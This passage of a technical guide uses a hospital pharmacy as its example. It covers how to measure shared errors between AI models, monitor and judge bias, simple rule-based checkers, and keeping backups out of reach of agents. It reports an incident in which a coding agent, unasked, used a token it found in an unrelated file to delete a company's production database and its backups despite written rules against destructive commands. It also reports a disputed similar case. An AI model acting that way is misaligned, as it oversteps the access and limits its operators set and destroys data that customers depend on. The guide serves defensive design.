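3. Run both models with the prompts, patient records and dose tables they will use in operation, and don't show either model the other's answer.
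4. Have a second pharmacist check every case that both models apparently got wrong.
5. Divide the number of joint errors by the number of the primary's errors.

The fourth step matters because a mistake by the pharmacist looks exactly like a shared error by the models. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 29 of their 529 questions because the models agreed with one another and contradicted the official answer. They could independently check the true value for four of these, and the models were right on all four.

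Reviewing only the prescriptions on which the models disagree saves labour but underestimates how often they fail together. In the example, that leaves 68 cases to review, including 38 of the primary's errors. The second model is also wrong on 8 of those 38, so the conditional failure probability appears to be 21% instead of 40%, because the review misses the 12 errors on which both models gave the same wrong answer. A better compromise is to review every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements, then scale up the number of errors found in the sample.

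Errors that staff have already noticed are a biased sample because they include only mistakes people can spot. The second model may be less likely to make those mistakes than the ones people miss.

The hospital should count dangerous and harmless errors separately. A dose band that is too high can let an overdose through, while one that is too low wastes a few minutes of a pharmacist's time. Beaumaster and Schrater show that shared errors hurt a system that fails only when both components are wrong, but help one that fails when either is wrong. If either model can hold a prescription, an overdose gets through only when both models miss it, so shared misses let more overdoses through. One model alone can cause an unnecessary hold, so shared false alarms reduce the number of these holds.

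### How many cases it takes

A small test can show that two models often fail together, but showing that they rarely do takes many more cases. If the fallback also fails on 20 of the primary model's 50 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the probability that the fallback fails when the primary does is about 28% to 54%, far above the 5% expected if their failures were independent.

Suppose the second model gets none of the primary's n errors wrong. If its true conditional failure probability were c, this would happen with probability (1 − c)ⁿ. Values of c that make this probability less than 5% can be ruled out with 95% confidence, which leaves an upper limit of roughly

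c ≈ 3 / n

If the fallback is correct on all 50 prescriptions that the primary model got wrong, the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability that it fails when the primary does is about 6%. Showing that this probability is below 1% takes about 300 primary errors if the fallback is correct on all of them, or about 470 if it fails on one. To find 300 primary errors, the hospital must label about 6,000 prescriptions if the primary is wrong 5% of the time and about 30,000 if it is wrong 1% of the time, so a more accurate primary makes the fallback harder to check.

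The rule assumes that the errors are unrelated. If one misread abbreviation causes 40 of the 50 errors, those 50 provide little more information than eleven unrelated errors would. Asking the models the same question again doesn't enlarge the sample either. The Fermi study collected about 350 answers per question from most of its models, but its confidence intervals treat each question as one unit.

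Few hospitals will label 30,000 prescriptions to approve a second model. A hospital that labels 1,000 may find 10 errors by the primary model, at a 1% error rate. Even if the second model gets all 10 right, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on how often it fails when the primary fails is about 26%. The hospital should then plan for a rate of 26%, or use a fallback whose independence can be shown without such a test, such as a rule-based dose limit that gets the patient's weight from a separate source.

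Benchmark results can't replace this test, because exam questions may not resemble the real workload. They contain no missing weights or faulty dose tables, so they leave out some of the errors that two models would share in the pharmacy. The mix of easy and hard cases also affects the result. In the earlier prescription example, a test with only hard prescriptions would show no more joint errors than independence predicts, although on the full mix the two models fail together eight times as often as independence predicts.

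## Judging whether a monitor can see the primary's errors

A monitor fails when it passes a wrong answer from the primary. The hospital can measure how often this happens with the same two-by-two table it uses for a second model, but the table needs many labelled prescriptions and provides little information about rare errors. It is easier to start by listing what the monitor and the primary share, because each shared item points to an error that the primary could make and the monitor could miss.

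| What they share | An error that passes both |
|---|---|
| The model | The primary slips when it converts a dose per kilogram into millilitres of syrup, and a copy of the same model makes the same slip |
| Training data | Most of the text that both models learned from gives an old maximum dose, which the regulator has since lowered |
| Input text | A nurse records a child's weight as 44 kg instead of 44 pounds (20 kg), and both models accept a dose for a child twice that size |
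| Retrieved documents | The search tool returns the guideline for the ordinary tablet, although the doctor prescribed the slow-release one |
| The definition of "correct" | Both prompts ask whether the dose is within the limit, and neither asks whether the patient already takes the same drug under another brand name |
| The channel that reports what happened | The allergy lookup fails, the primary writes "no allergies found", and the monitor reads that sentence instead of the allergy record |

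Buying the monitor from another developer removes the shared model and perhaps some of the shared training data. The other four items depend on how the hospital connects the monitor, so using a different model doesn't remove them. The hospital could remove them by letting the monitor run its own allergy lookup, take the patient's weight from the ward's scales and search for guidelines separately. Hostile text that misleads the primary may also mislead a monitor that reads the same text.

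### Do models go easy on answers like their own?

A monitor can be more accurate than the primary and still miss many of the primary's errors. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company on the HELM leaderboard as a judge, grading the other models against its answers. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underestimated stronger models because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

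If the pharmacy estimated the primary's error rate by counting disagreements with the second model, it would miss cases where both models gave the same wrong answer and count the second model's mistakes as the primary's. Kim and colleagues advise checking each pair of judge and model against known right answers.

Many AI judges have no answer key and decide whether an answer looks right. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models, all from 2024, mark free-text answers to exam questions from 39 models. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84. After the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model did better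 on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

More recent models also rank their own answers highly. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight unlabelled answers to every question. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Naming the model behind each answer reduced the average gap by less than a tenth of a place, so hiding names is a weak safeguard.

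A monitor has to decide whether a single answer is safe, which is a different task from ranking eight answers. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did but gave them lower marks, perhaps because it marks every model strictly. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so it is unclear whether the models' judgments of their own answers or those of the outside judges were closer to the truth. Longer answers also tended to rank better, by 1.31 places for each doubling in length. A pharmacy monitor that reads the primary's long justification may approve decisions too easily, so the hospital could show it only the prescription, the record and the decision.

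In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) find much less self-preference. They point out that a judge often chooses its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it, so they compared how often a judge chose its own wrong answer with how often it chose another model's wrong answer to the same question. When they repeated four earlier studies this way, about half of the results lost statistical significance. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers 33.5% of the time, but it chose other models' wrong answers 7.6 percentage points more often. Some bias remained on another test, where Gemma 2 9B chose its own inferior answers 43.5% of the time, 22.9 points more often than other models' inferior answers. The judges were mostly small, older models.

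*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences. Even in the raw scores, only three of ten judges significantly favoured their own work, and two marked it down. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three AI agents reviewed one another's research papers and differed far more in strictness than in how they treated their own work. Every agent received its lowest scores from Codex and its highest from Kimi Code.

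When a monitor passes an overdose, the right remedy depends on the cause, even though the effect on the patient is the same. If the cause is self-preference, a bias toward answers that resemble the monitor's own, a model from another family should help. If the case is too hard for the monitor, another model of similar ability will probably pass the overdose too, and the hospital needs better information or a different kind of check.

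### Review by the model that did the work

The simplest monitor is the primary itself, asked to check its answer before the software acts on it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this by having models write changes to computer code and then rate them for correctness. When a model saw its code in a fresh conversation, it rated a randomly chosen working change above a randomly chosen faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated the code in reply to a follow-up question in the same conversation, and to 89% when it did so in the same response that produced the code. The models became more lenient mainly towards their faulty code. A monitor should therefore at least run in a separate session.

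In Song (2026), *When Does a Second Model Help?*, a model reviewing its own work did little better in a fresh session than in the original one. The test used 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) containing 150 planted errors. On a score that combines errors found with false reports, the model reached 28.6% in the fresh session and 27.1% in the original, a difference that could be due to chance.

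Adding another model helped more. Two fresh reviews by the authoring model found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using different models. A cheaper outside model did no better than the authoring model. These figures need confirmation, because Song excluded one set of reviews whose origin was uncertain, and the remaining records for the authoring model lack its raw output.

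A weaker reviewer can also do harm. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote each program, and a reviewer could rewrite it but not run it. The table gives the share of 116 programming tasks that the final programs solved.

| Author | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

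GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts considerably, so a model's review of its own work can help. But when GPT-5.5 reviewed Opus's drafts, it fixed three programs and broke thirteen. No arrangement that included review did better than Opus working alone.

In the pharmacy, the monitor should therefore be able to hold a prescription but not change the dose. A pharmacist can clear a mistaken hold in a few minutes, but a mistaken dose change would introduce a new error after the last check.

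### A simple checker that may be perfect

All these monitors are language models, so the hospital can learn how often they miss the primary's errors only by testing them. A fixed dose limit is simple enough that someone can also judge it by examining it completely.

Such a checker offers more than the lower overlap in hard inputs that the Littlewood-Miller model describes. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, start from the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. One has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could claim it was free of faults. The other is hard-wired and much simpler, and might have no design faults at all. Littlewood and Rushby call a component "perfect" if it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs. They then consider the probability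 that the simple component is imperfect, meaning that it would fail in at least one case.

An overdose gets through only if the primary clears it and the checker misses it, which a perfect checker never does. Littlewood and Rushby make the worst assumption about an imperfect checker, that it fails every time the primary does. This gives

P(both fail) ≤ P(primary fails) × P(checker is imperfect)

The multiplication is valid here, although it would be wrong for two language models. The checker either contains a fault or does not, and this does not change from one prescription to the next. A failure by the primary on a hard prescription therefore does not make a fault in the checker any more or less likely.

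Suppose that 4 of the primary's 40 daily errors are doses above the safe maximum, which is 0.1% of prescriptions. If the checker has a 5% probability of being imperfect, then

0.1% × 5% = 0.005%

This is one overdose every five days, but that figure averages two different situations. There is a 95% chance that the checker catches every such overdose, and a 5% chance that it lets through up to four a day.

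To match the figure, a second language model would have to miss no more than 5% of these overdoses. To show this with 95% confidence, the hospital would have to label about 60,000 prescriptions to find about 60 overdoses, and the model would have to catch all of them.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- **The two components share nothing that can make both fail.** Littlewood and Rushby add a separate term for shared causes. If wrong weights in the patient record let an overdose past both components in 0.05% of prescriptions, the total rises from 0.005% to 0.055%, and improving the checker's code will hardly change it.
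- **The checker really is simple.** Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, limit the result to this special case. The dose table counts as part of the checker. If it holds 2,000 limits and each has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the probability of at least one wrong limit is already 18%.
- **Nobody has found a fault in it.** One missed overdose in testing proves that the checker is imperfect. The bound then returns to 0.1%, the primary's own failure rate, until the hospital has a new or fully re-examined checker.
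- **Someone can justify the 5%.** It expresses a judgement based on testing and analysis. Littlewood and Rushby consider 0.01% to 1% credible for software that engineers have verified mathematically, but they admit that the field has no experience of assessing such probabilities.

The bound also covers only the failure the checker looks for. A dose limit cannot detect the wrong drug at a permitted dose, an allergy, a dose that is too low, or two prescriptions that are safe separately but not together. In this example, it does not catch the other 36 errors a day.

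### Handing control to a simpler system

Stopping the primary is enough only if the work can wait. A held prescription can usually wait for a pharmacist, but a machine that is already acting on a patient needs something to take over. Engineers therefore pair a complex controller with a simple one they trust, in a design called Simplex, or run-time assurance. A small program monitors the machine and gives control to the simple controller before the machine reaches a dangerous state.

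Suppose the hospital let a machine-learning model adjust an insulin pump, backed up by a simple controller that stops the insulin and calls a nurse. The patient's blood sugar must stay above 4 millimoles per litre. If it can fall by 0.1 a minute for 30 minutes after the pump stops, it can drop by a further 3, so the controller must take over by the time the reading reaches 7.

The protection then depends on the sensor, the switching program and the simple controller, and nobody has to prove anything about the model. But if the model and the switching program use the same faulty sensor, neither will detect the danger. A wide safety margin also means that the simple controller will often take over when the model was working well.

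Aircraft guidelines apply similar reasoning to monitors. According to Littlewood and Rushby, a system that needs level A, the highest level of assurance, can have a main component at level C if its monitor meets level A. The hospital should likewise put more effort into verifying the dose limit than its few lines of code might suggest.

### How a monitor fails without anyone noticing

A monitor may be silent because it has nothing to report or because it is broken. It may have crashed while the software treats a missing reply as approval. An update may have made it more lenient, or its alarms may go to a mailbox nobody reads.

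Another component can suppress the alarm. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the movement of fuel between tanks, and the aircraft used whichever seemed healthier. The one in use gave correct commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device measured the low fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its reading unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. In the pharmacy, the dose limit must be able to hold a prescription even when the primary reports no problem.

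A *heartbeat* is a short message that a component sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. If the monitor sends one every minute and the software holds all prescriptions when two heartbeats are missing, a crash does little damage. However, the monitor can keep sending heartbeats while its model approves every prescription.

Planted errors test whether the monitor still catches mistakes. The hospital adds prescriptions with known errors for invented patients and counts how many reach a pharmacist's screen as alarms. Suppose the monitor normally misses 40% of errors, as the second model did in the earlier test. With ten planted errors a day, it should miss about four. It would miss all ten by chance only about once in 10,000 days, so a day without a catch almost certainly means that something is broken. A gradual decline takes longer to detect. If the miss rate rises to 60%, the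 expected weekly misses rise from 28 to 42.

Planted errors need to resemble real ones, since a monitor that catches a hundredfold overdose may miss a twofold one. The hospital can base them on past incidents and on the list of what the monitor shares with the primary. They must not carry a name or number that shows the monitor they are planted, and a separate block must keep the dispensing machine from filling them. Because someone else wrote them, planted errors won't reveal whether the monitor is lenient towards its own work. Khullar and colleagues found this leniency when a model reviews itself in the same conversation.

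### The cost of false alarms

Suppose the monitor catches 60% of the primary's 40 daily errors and wrongly holds 3% of the 3,960 correct answers. It then raises 24 real alarms and 119 false ones a day. At five minutes each, the false alarms take up about ten hours of pharmacists' time a day. Only one alarm in six is real, so busy staff may start to dismiss them. If they dismiss a quarter of the real alarms, the monitor helps them stop 18 errors a day instead of 24.

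A false alarm can also be dangerous. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor on the aircraft treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset that temporarily blanked the pilots' instruments. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor worked as specified and that the mistake was in the choice of limit and response.

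A dose limit can cause similar harm. Patients with severe pesticide poisoning may need far more atropine, an antidote, than the usual maximum. The hospital could set a lower limit that triggers a pharmacist's review and a higher one that blocks the dose but that an authorised doctor can quickly override. It should set these limits for each drug by comparing the harm from a delay with the harm from an overdose.

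### Choosing between a second model, a rule and both

The table continues the example with daily results. It assumes that the second model misses 40% of every kind of error, that the dose limit has a 5% chance of being imperfect, and that the limit wrongly holds 0.1% of correct answers. It leaves out causes that all components share, such as a wrong weight.

| Check on the primary | Doses above the limit that get through | Other errors that get through | False alarms |
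|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 36 | 0 |
| Second model | 1.6 | 14.4 | 119 |
| Dose limit | At most 0.2 on average | 36 | 4 |
| Both, and either can hold | At most 0.2 on average | 14.4 | Up to 123 |

The pharmacy needs both. The second model alone would let through about eleven overdoses a week, and the dose limit alone would miss nine tenths of the errors. For other systems, a designer can use this rule:

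- Use a rule-based check when the harm can be written as a limit on a few values, and when the checker can get those values from a source that the primary does not control.
- Use a second model when the error lies in the meaning of a text. First measure how many of the primary's errors it misses, and make sure that staff can handle its false alarms.
- Use both when serious harm can arise in either way. Let each one hold an answer, and don't let either overrule the other's hold.
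- If no rule can express the harm and no second model has passed the test, have a person check that kind of case.

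## Keeping backups out of reach of the agent that may destroy them

A monitor can hold back a wrong answer, but it can't reverse an action an agent has already taken. If an agent deletes the pharmacy's records, the hospital needs a copy that the agent could not also delete.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted its production database, the one its customers relied on. The founder, Jer Crane, described the loss a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By Crane's account, the deletion went as follows:

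1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that did not match.
2. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an API token, a string of characters that lets a program give commands to a service, and found one in a file unrelated to its task.
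4. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also worked for every other command, including deletion.
5. The agent sent a single command. Railway's API asked for no confirmation and deleted the volume, which held the production data. This took nine seconds.
6. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they disappeared with it.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

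PocketOS had given the agent written rules against destructive commands. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later account is weak evidence of what led to the action, but the rules did not prevent it. Crane concludes that such rules are only advice to the model, and that the API and the tokens have to enforce the limits.

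### Crane's account and Railway's

Railway gave its side a few days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab confirms the token and the single command but reports a much better outcome.

| | Crane, about 30 hours after the deletion | Railway, after the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Every Railway token could do anything | Narrower tokens existed, but this one had access to the whole account |
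| The volume's backups | Deleted with the volume | The deletion spread to them and made them look unavailable |
| Other copies | One usable backup, three months old | Off-site disaster copies, which Railway keeps for every customer |
| Outcome | Three months of reservations and new customers missing | All data restored |

The two accounts of the outcome are compatible, because Crane wrote before Railway had recovered anything. What happened to the volume's backups is less clear. Abdelwahab writes that they looked unavailable, while Railway's manual, *Backups*, warns that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. Railway's changelog *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026), published on 1 May, describes the old API command as having "no recovery path". Most likely the customer could not recover the data but Railway's staff could. Abdelwahab does not say which copy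 they used.

Crane's account shows that a single token could delete all the backups a customer could see and restore. A mistaken deletion with valid credentials was therefore certain to destroy them too, however reliable the disks were. Railway's account shows that a copy the token can't delete can save the data even when the customer doesn't know it exists. But Railway kept such copies for hardware failures and natural disasters, not for customers' mistakes. PocketOS could not restore them itself, and more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

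The hospital should therefore leave a provider's private copies out of its plan unless the contract requires the provider to give access to them within a stated time. It should also store a list of the copies outside the cloud account, because staff who see an empty backup page may start rebuilding records by hand when a good copy still exists.

### The one-token test

PocketOS's loss suggests checking whether any single token, account or command can destroy both the data and its backup. If one can, the backup does not protect against an agent that has or gains access to that token, account or command.

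All three parts of the test matter:

- **One token.** The agent at PocketOS used a token that nobody had given it. The test therefore has to include every credential in any file, setting or password store that the agent can read.
- **One account.** Two tokens with separate rights still give no protection against the loss of the account they both belong to. On 20 May 2026, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024), which its author republished with a note on the new incident, Google Cloud blocked Railway's own account and took Railway offline. A customer with both data and backups at Railway would probably have lost access to both, although nobody had deleted anything.
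- **One command.** Deleting a container can delete everything inside it. An agent without permission to delete backups may still have permission to delete the volume, project or account that contains them.

Following Railway's instructions for databases can leave backups within an agent's reach. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* warns that only a separate export of the data survives the deletion of a volume or project, and recommends a program that makes one every day. The guide allows storage outside Railway, but its worked example creates the storage in the same project as the database and gives the export program the keys. The guide also suggests that the program delete old exports, which requires permission to delete. An agent that gains control of the program could erase every export, and an agent with a token for the whole project could probably erase the database as well.

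### Listing who can delete each copy

The hospital can answer the question for a real system by listing every identity that can delete each copy. An identity is anything that can log in or issue commands, including staff, programs, agents and the provider's own systems.

1. List the live data and every copy, along with the volume, project, account and encryption key that each depends on.
2. For each one, list the identities that can delete it, overwrite it or shorten the time it is kept. Include those that can delete its container or its encryption key, since an encrypted copy is useless without the key.
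3. Add every identity that can give itself one of these rights, for example by editing permissions, creating a new token, resetting someone's password or changing a program that already has the right.
4. Repeat the third step for the identities just added, until no new ones appear.
5. Find out where each credential is stored, and add any agent that can read it there.

Suppose the pharmacy keeps its nightly backups in the same cloud account as the live records, and adds a weekly copy with a second provider. The list might look like this:

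| Identity | Live records | Nightly backups | Weekly copy at second provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery agent | Yes | Yes, through the account's credentials | No |
| Backup program | No, it can only read them | Yes, it removes old ones | No, it can only add new ones |
| Developer | Yes | Yes, by changing the backup program | No |
| IT administrator | Yes | Yes | Yes, by resetting the password there |
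| First provider's systems | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second provider's systems | No | No | Yes |

Any row with "yes" in every column is a minimal cut set with one member. Only the IT administrator has such a row, but an agent running on the administrator's computer could inherit the same access. The hospital can remove this weakness by giving the second provider's account a separate login with a password the administrator can't reset. Without the weekly copy, four of the six identities could destroy everything.

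The third step is easy to skip because most permission screens show only what an identity can do now. The developer in the table has no permission to delete backups, but can add a line of code to a program that has it.

### When the provider deletes the data

Two rows of the table cover the providers, because a provider's own systems can delete data without using the customer's credentials. In May 2024, with no AI agent involved, Google Cloud's systems deleted data belonging to UniSuper, an Australian retirement fund with about 615,000 members.

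Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the loss to early 2023, when Google's staff set up a private cloud for UniSuper with an internal tool and left one field blank. The system filled in a default term of one year and automatically deleted the private cloud when the term ended. UniSuper got no warning because Google warned customers only about deletions they had requested.

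UniSuper's Google Cloud environment was duplicated in two locations, but the deletion affected both, according to the companies' joint statement quoted in iTnews' *UniSuper's Google Cloud environment was deleted*. In Investment Magazine's *An implausible planning scenario inside the UniSuper member services outage* (2024), UniSuper's chief executive, Peter Chun, described two private clouds and said the deletion "wiped both clouds". Google's later review mentions only one deleted private cloud, spread over two zones, and notes that UniSuper's other private clouds and its Google account survived. Under either description, the second location protected against a fire or a power cut but not against a deletion that covered both locations.

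The joint statement credits backups with another provider for limiting the data loss. Google Cloud reports that backups in its ordinary storage service, in the same region, also survived and helped with the recovery. This makes The Pragmatic Engineer's claim that UniSuper would have lost everything it stored with Google without the other provider's backups doubtful. The backups in Google's storage service survived because the deletion applied to a different service. If Google had deleted or blocked the whole account, only the copies elsewhere would have helped.

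The hospital cannot list every automatic process at its provider, but it doesn't need to if it assumes that the provider can delete everything stored there. It then has to keep one copy with someone else. It can also ask the provider to confirm in writing that none of the hospital's services has an end date.

### What each remedy leaves uncovered

Several remedies can keep a copy out of an agent's reach, and each has gaps that another has to cover.

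| Remedy | Helps when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, short-lived tokens | An agent finds a credential left over from another task | The agent's own task requires the right to delete or overwrite |
| Delayed deletion | Someone notices the loss during the delay | Nobody notices in time, the agent overwrites data instead, or another command skips the delay |
| A copy in another account | An agent misuses the first account's credentials | One login controls both accounts, or the provider fails |
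| A copy with another provider | The first provider deletes data or blocks the account | One computer holds the keys to both |
| A copy that nobody can alter for a set time | An agent or a person misuses any login, even an administrator's | The data were already wrong, or the lock ends before anyone notices |
| A second person's approval | One person or agent makes a mistake | The second person approves without checking, or an agent can use both logins |

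Abdelwahab describes three kinds of Railway token, covering an account, a workspace or a single project. These limit where a token works but not what it can do there. A token that covered only PocketOS's production project could still have deleted the production volume. To manage domains safely, PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains, which is why Crane asks for limits on the type of operation as well as on where a token works. Short lifetimes reduce the number of old tokens left on disks, but even a one-hour token lasts long enough for a nine-second deletion.

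Abdelwahab also recommends connecting agents through a Railway service that uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and claims that an agent cannot go rogue there. That is true only if the agent has no other way to access Railway. At PocketOS, the agent called the API directly with a token it had found, so the hospital has to cancel its old tokens when it introduces safer ones.

With **delayed deletion**, the provider hides deleted data but keeps them for a while so that the customer can restore them. Railway's web dashboard already had a 48-hour delay in April, but the API command that the agent used did not. Railway has since extended the delay to the API, and Abdelwahab reports that the delay now applies to the volume's backups too. The hospital should check every route to deletion, including old commands that few people use.

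Forty-eight hours is also a short time in which to undo a deletion. The pharmacy would notice within minutes if its live records vanished. But if an agent deletes an archive of old allergy notes at 17:00 on a Friday and nobody tries to open it before 8:00 on Monday, the deletion will have become permanent 15 hours earlier.

When backups are kept in a second account, a program in the main account usually sends the copies there, so it must hold a credential for the second account. If that credential can delete copies, an agent in the main account could use it to destroy the backups. It is safer for a program in the second account to fetch the copies, using a credential that can only read the live data. An agent in the main account then has no credential for the backups, though it can still stop new copies by cancelling the read credential. The second account should therefore raise an alarm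 when a day passes without a new copy.

Many storage services can lock a file, refusing to change or delete it before a set date. Some offer a weaker lock that an administrator with a special permission can lift early, which puts that administrator back in the table of identities. A strict lock also prevents the hospital from erasing a patient's data early, even when the law requires it, so the lock should last no longer than the hospital needs.

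**Approval.** Crane wants confirmation that an agent cannot complete on its own, and suggests typing the volume's name or answering a text message. Typing the name is a weak check because an agent can do it as easily as a person can. A message to a second person's phone is better, provided it shows which volume the command would delete and what the volume contains. These details should come from the storage system, since a description written by the agent could repeat the agent's mistake.

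### Retention and the time it takes to notice

All these remedies protect copies from deletion, but an agent can also corrupt records without deleting anything, for example by converting patients' weights from pounds to kilograms a second time. A delay on deletion doesn't help in this case, because the backup program copies the wrong weights, and each new copy brings the last correct one closer to its expiry date.

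The hospital needs a copy from before the damage, so what matters is how far back the oldest copy goes. Suppose that copies are an interval I apart and that the provider keeps each one for a time R. Just before the oldest copy expires, its age is R. Just after, the oldest remaining copy has an age of R − I. The hospital can therefore count only on

guaranteed reach = R − I

Railway publishes three schedules, which a customer can use together:

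| Schedule | Kept for | Guaranteed reach |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 6 days | 5 days |
| Weekly | 27 days | 20 days |
| Monthly (every 30 days) | 89 days | 59 days |

Suppose an agent corrupts the weights on day 0 and a pharmacist notices on day 9. The daily copies go back no further than day 3, so they all contain the wrong weights, and a hospital that kept only daily copies would have no clean one. The weekly copies are certain to include a clean one, taken at most seven days before the damage. If the pharmacist noticed on day 23, there might be no clean weekly copy left, and the hospital would then have to use a monthly one from up to 30 days before the damage. After day 89, no clean copy would be left.

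On day 9, the newest clean weekly copy could be 16 days old, and the pharmacy would have checked 64,000 prescriptions since it was made. Replacing the live records with that copy would discard everything staff had entered since. It is better to restore the copy beside the live database, compare the two and correct only the weights.

Another Railway feature, point-in-time recovery, suits this case well. It stores a continuous record of changes to the database that goes back roughly four weeks. On day 9, the hospital could recreate the database as it was one minute before the corruption, in a new service beside the original. This works only if someone turned the feature on before the damage and staff can tell when the damage began. If the agent had changed twenty weights a day since day 0, staff would need a log of its actions, stored where the agent couldn't edit it, to find the first change.

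The hospital can base its schedule on the longest time an error might go unnoticed. If pharmacists audit a sample of records every 30 days and need up to a week to trace a problem, the backups have to reach back at least 37 days. The monthly schedule reaches back 59 days, which is enough, but the weekly one falls short. A lock on the copies should last just as long. If the audit often misses the error, the backups should reach back further.

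### Where a copy can be restored

Railway's volume backups can be restored only into the project and environment they came from. If an agent deletes the whole project, or the provider blocks the account, a surviving volume backup would be unusable because there would be nowhere to restore it. An exported copy can be moved to another provider or a laptop.

Restoring into the same place is also risky when an agent caused the loss, because the agent may still have access. Before restoring anything, the hospital should cancel the agent's credentials and any others it could have read.

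Staff may also have to try more than one backup before they find a clean one. Railway's two guides conflict on what happens to newer backups when a customer restores an older one. According to *Backups*, they stay on the previous volume, which Railway keeps, but according to *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, the restore removes them. Until Railway resolves this, a customer should export the newer backups before restoring an older one.

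A service also needs more than its data. At UniSuper, teams from both companies worked around the clock for several days to restore the data and rebuild the private cloud, its network and security settings, and its applications. The pharmacy's separate copy should therefore include the prompts, dose table, software and settings.

### When every copy of the finished work is gone

In October 2026, *The Challenge*, a Swedish reality show for the broadcaster TV4, lost its finished edit and had no usable backup. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarises a report on the loss by the newspaper Aftonbladet. Anonymous sources told the newspaper that the production company had given an AI agent access to the server that held the edited season, and that the agent had deleted the whole season. They put the loss at many hundreds of days of work.

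The case is poor evidence about AI agents because TV4 disputes the agent's role. TV4 first confirmed only a technical breakdown. Its programme director then blamed human factors and a failed backup system but did not entirely rule out AI, according to Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*. A TV4 investigation attributed the loss to "the human factor" and not to AI, but TV4 has kept the details private, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, also reports TV4's denial.

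The TV4 case is better evidence about backups, because TV4 itself acknowledges that the backup failed. Nobody has explained why. One action may have destroyed both the edit and its copy, or the backup may have stopped working earlier without anyone noticing. The one-token test would reveal only the first problem, and finding the second requires a trial restore.

The raw footage survived, so the production company can edit the season again, though TV4 had to move the premiere from 22 November to 2027. PocketOS's customers similarly recovered some bookings from payment records and emails that the agent could not reach. The pharmacy can prepare for this kind of recovery by storing every prescription and weight measurement as it arrives, in a separate account where programs can add entries but not change them. Rebuilding the patient records from these entries would be slow, but it would work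 even if every backup had failed.

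## Recovery agents, repair tools and people during an outage

To restore a system from a clean backup, a person or program has to find the fault, log in, start the restore and check the result. In the pharmacy, the recovery agent tries first and the IT staff take over if it fails. Both use tools that the fault may also have broken.

### What a recovery agent needs while the system is broken

Suppose the pharmacy's agent uses the same model as the primary, runs in the same cloud account as the service and reads its instructions from a file there.

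| The agent needs | What the pharmacy's agent has | What takes it away | A safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reachable model | The primary's model, from the same provider | The outage it should repair | Another developer's model, and a plain script for restarts and rollbacks |
| Readings that do not pass through the failed part | Logs stored beside the service | A full disk or a broken network link | A program elsewhere that sends a test prescription every minute |
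| A working control plane | The cloud provider's management interface | An overload or outage at the cloud provider | A standby service that is already running |
| Credentials that can still be checked | A token that the login service verifies | A failure of the login service | An emergency account that uses a different login service |
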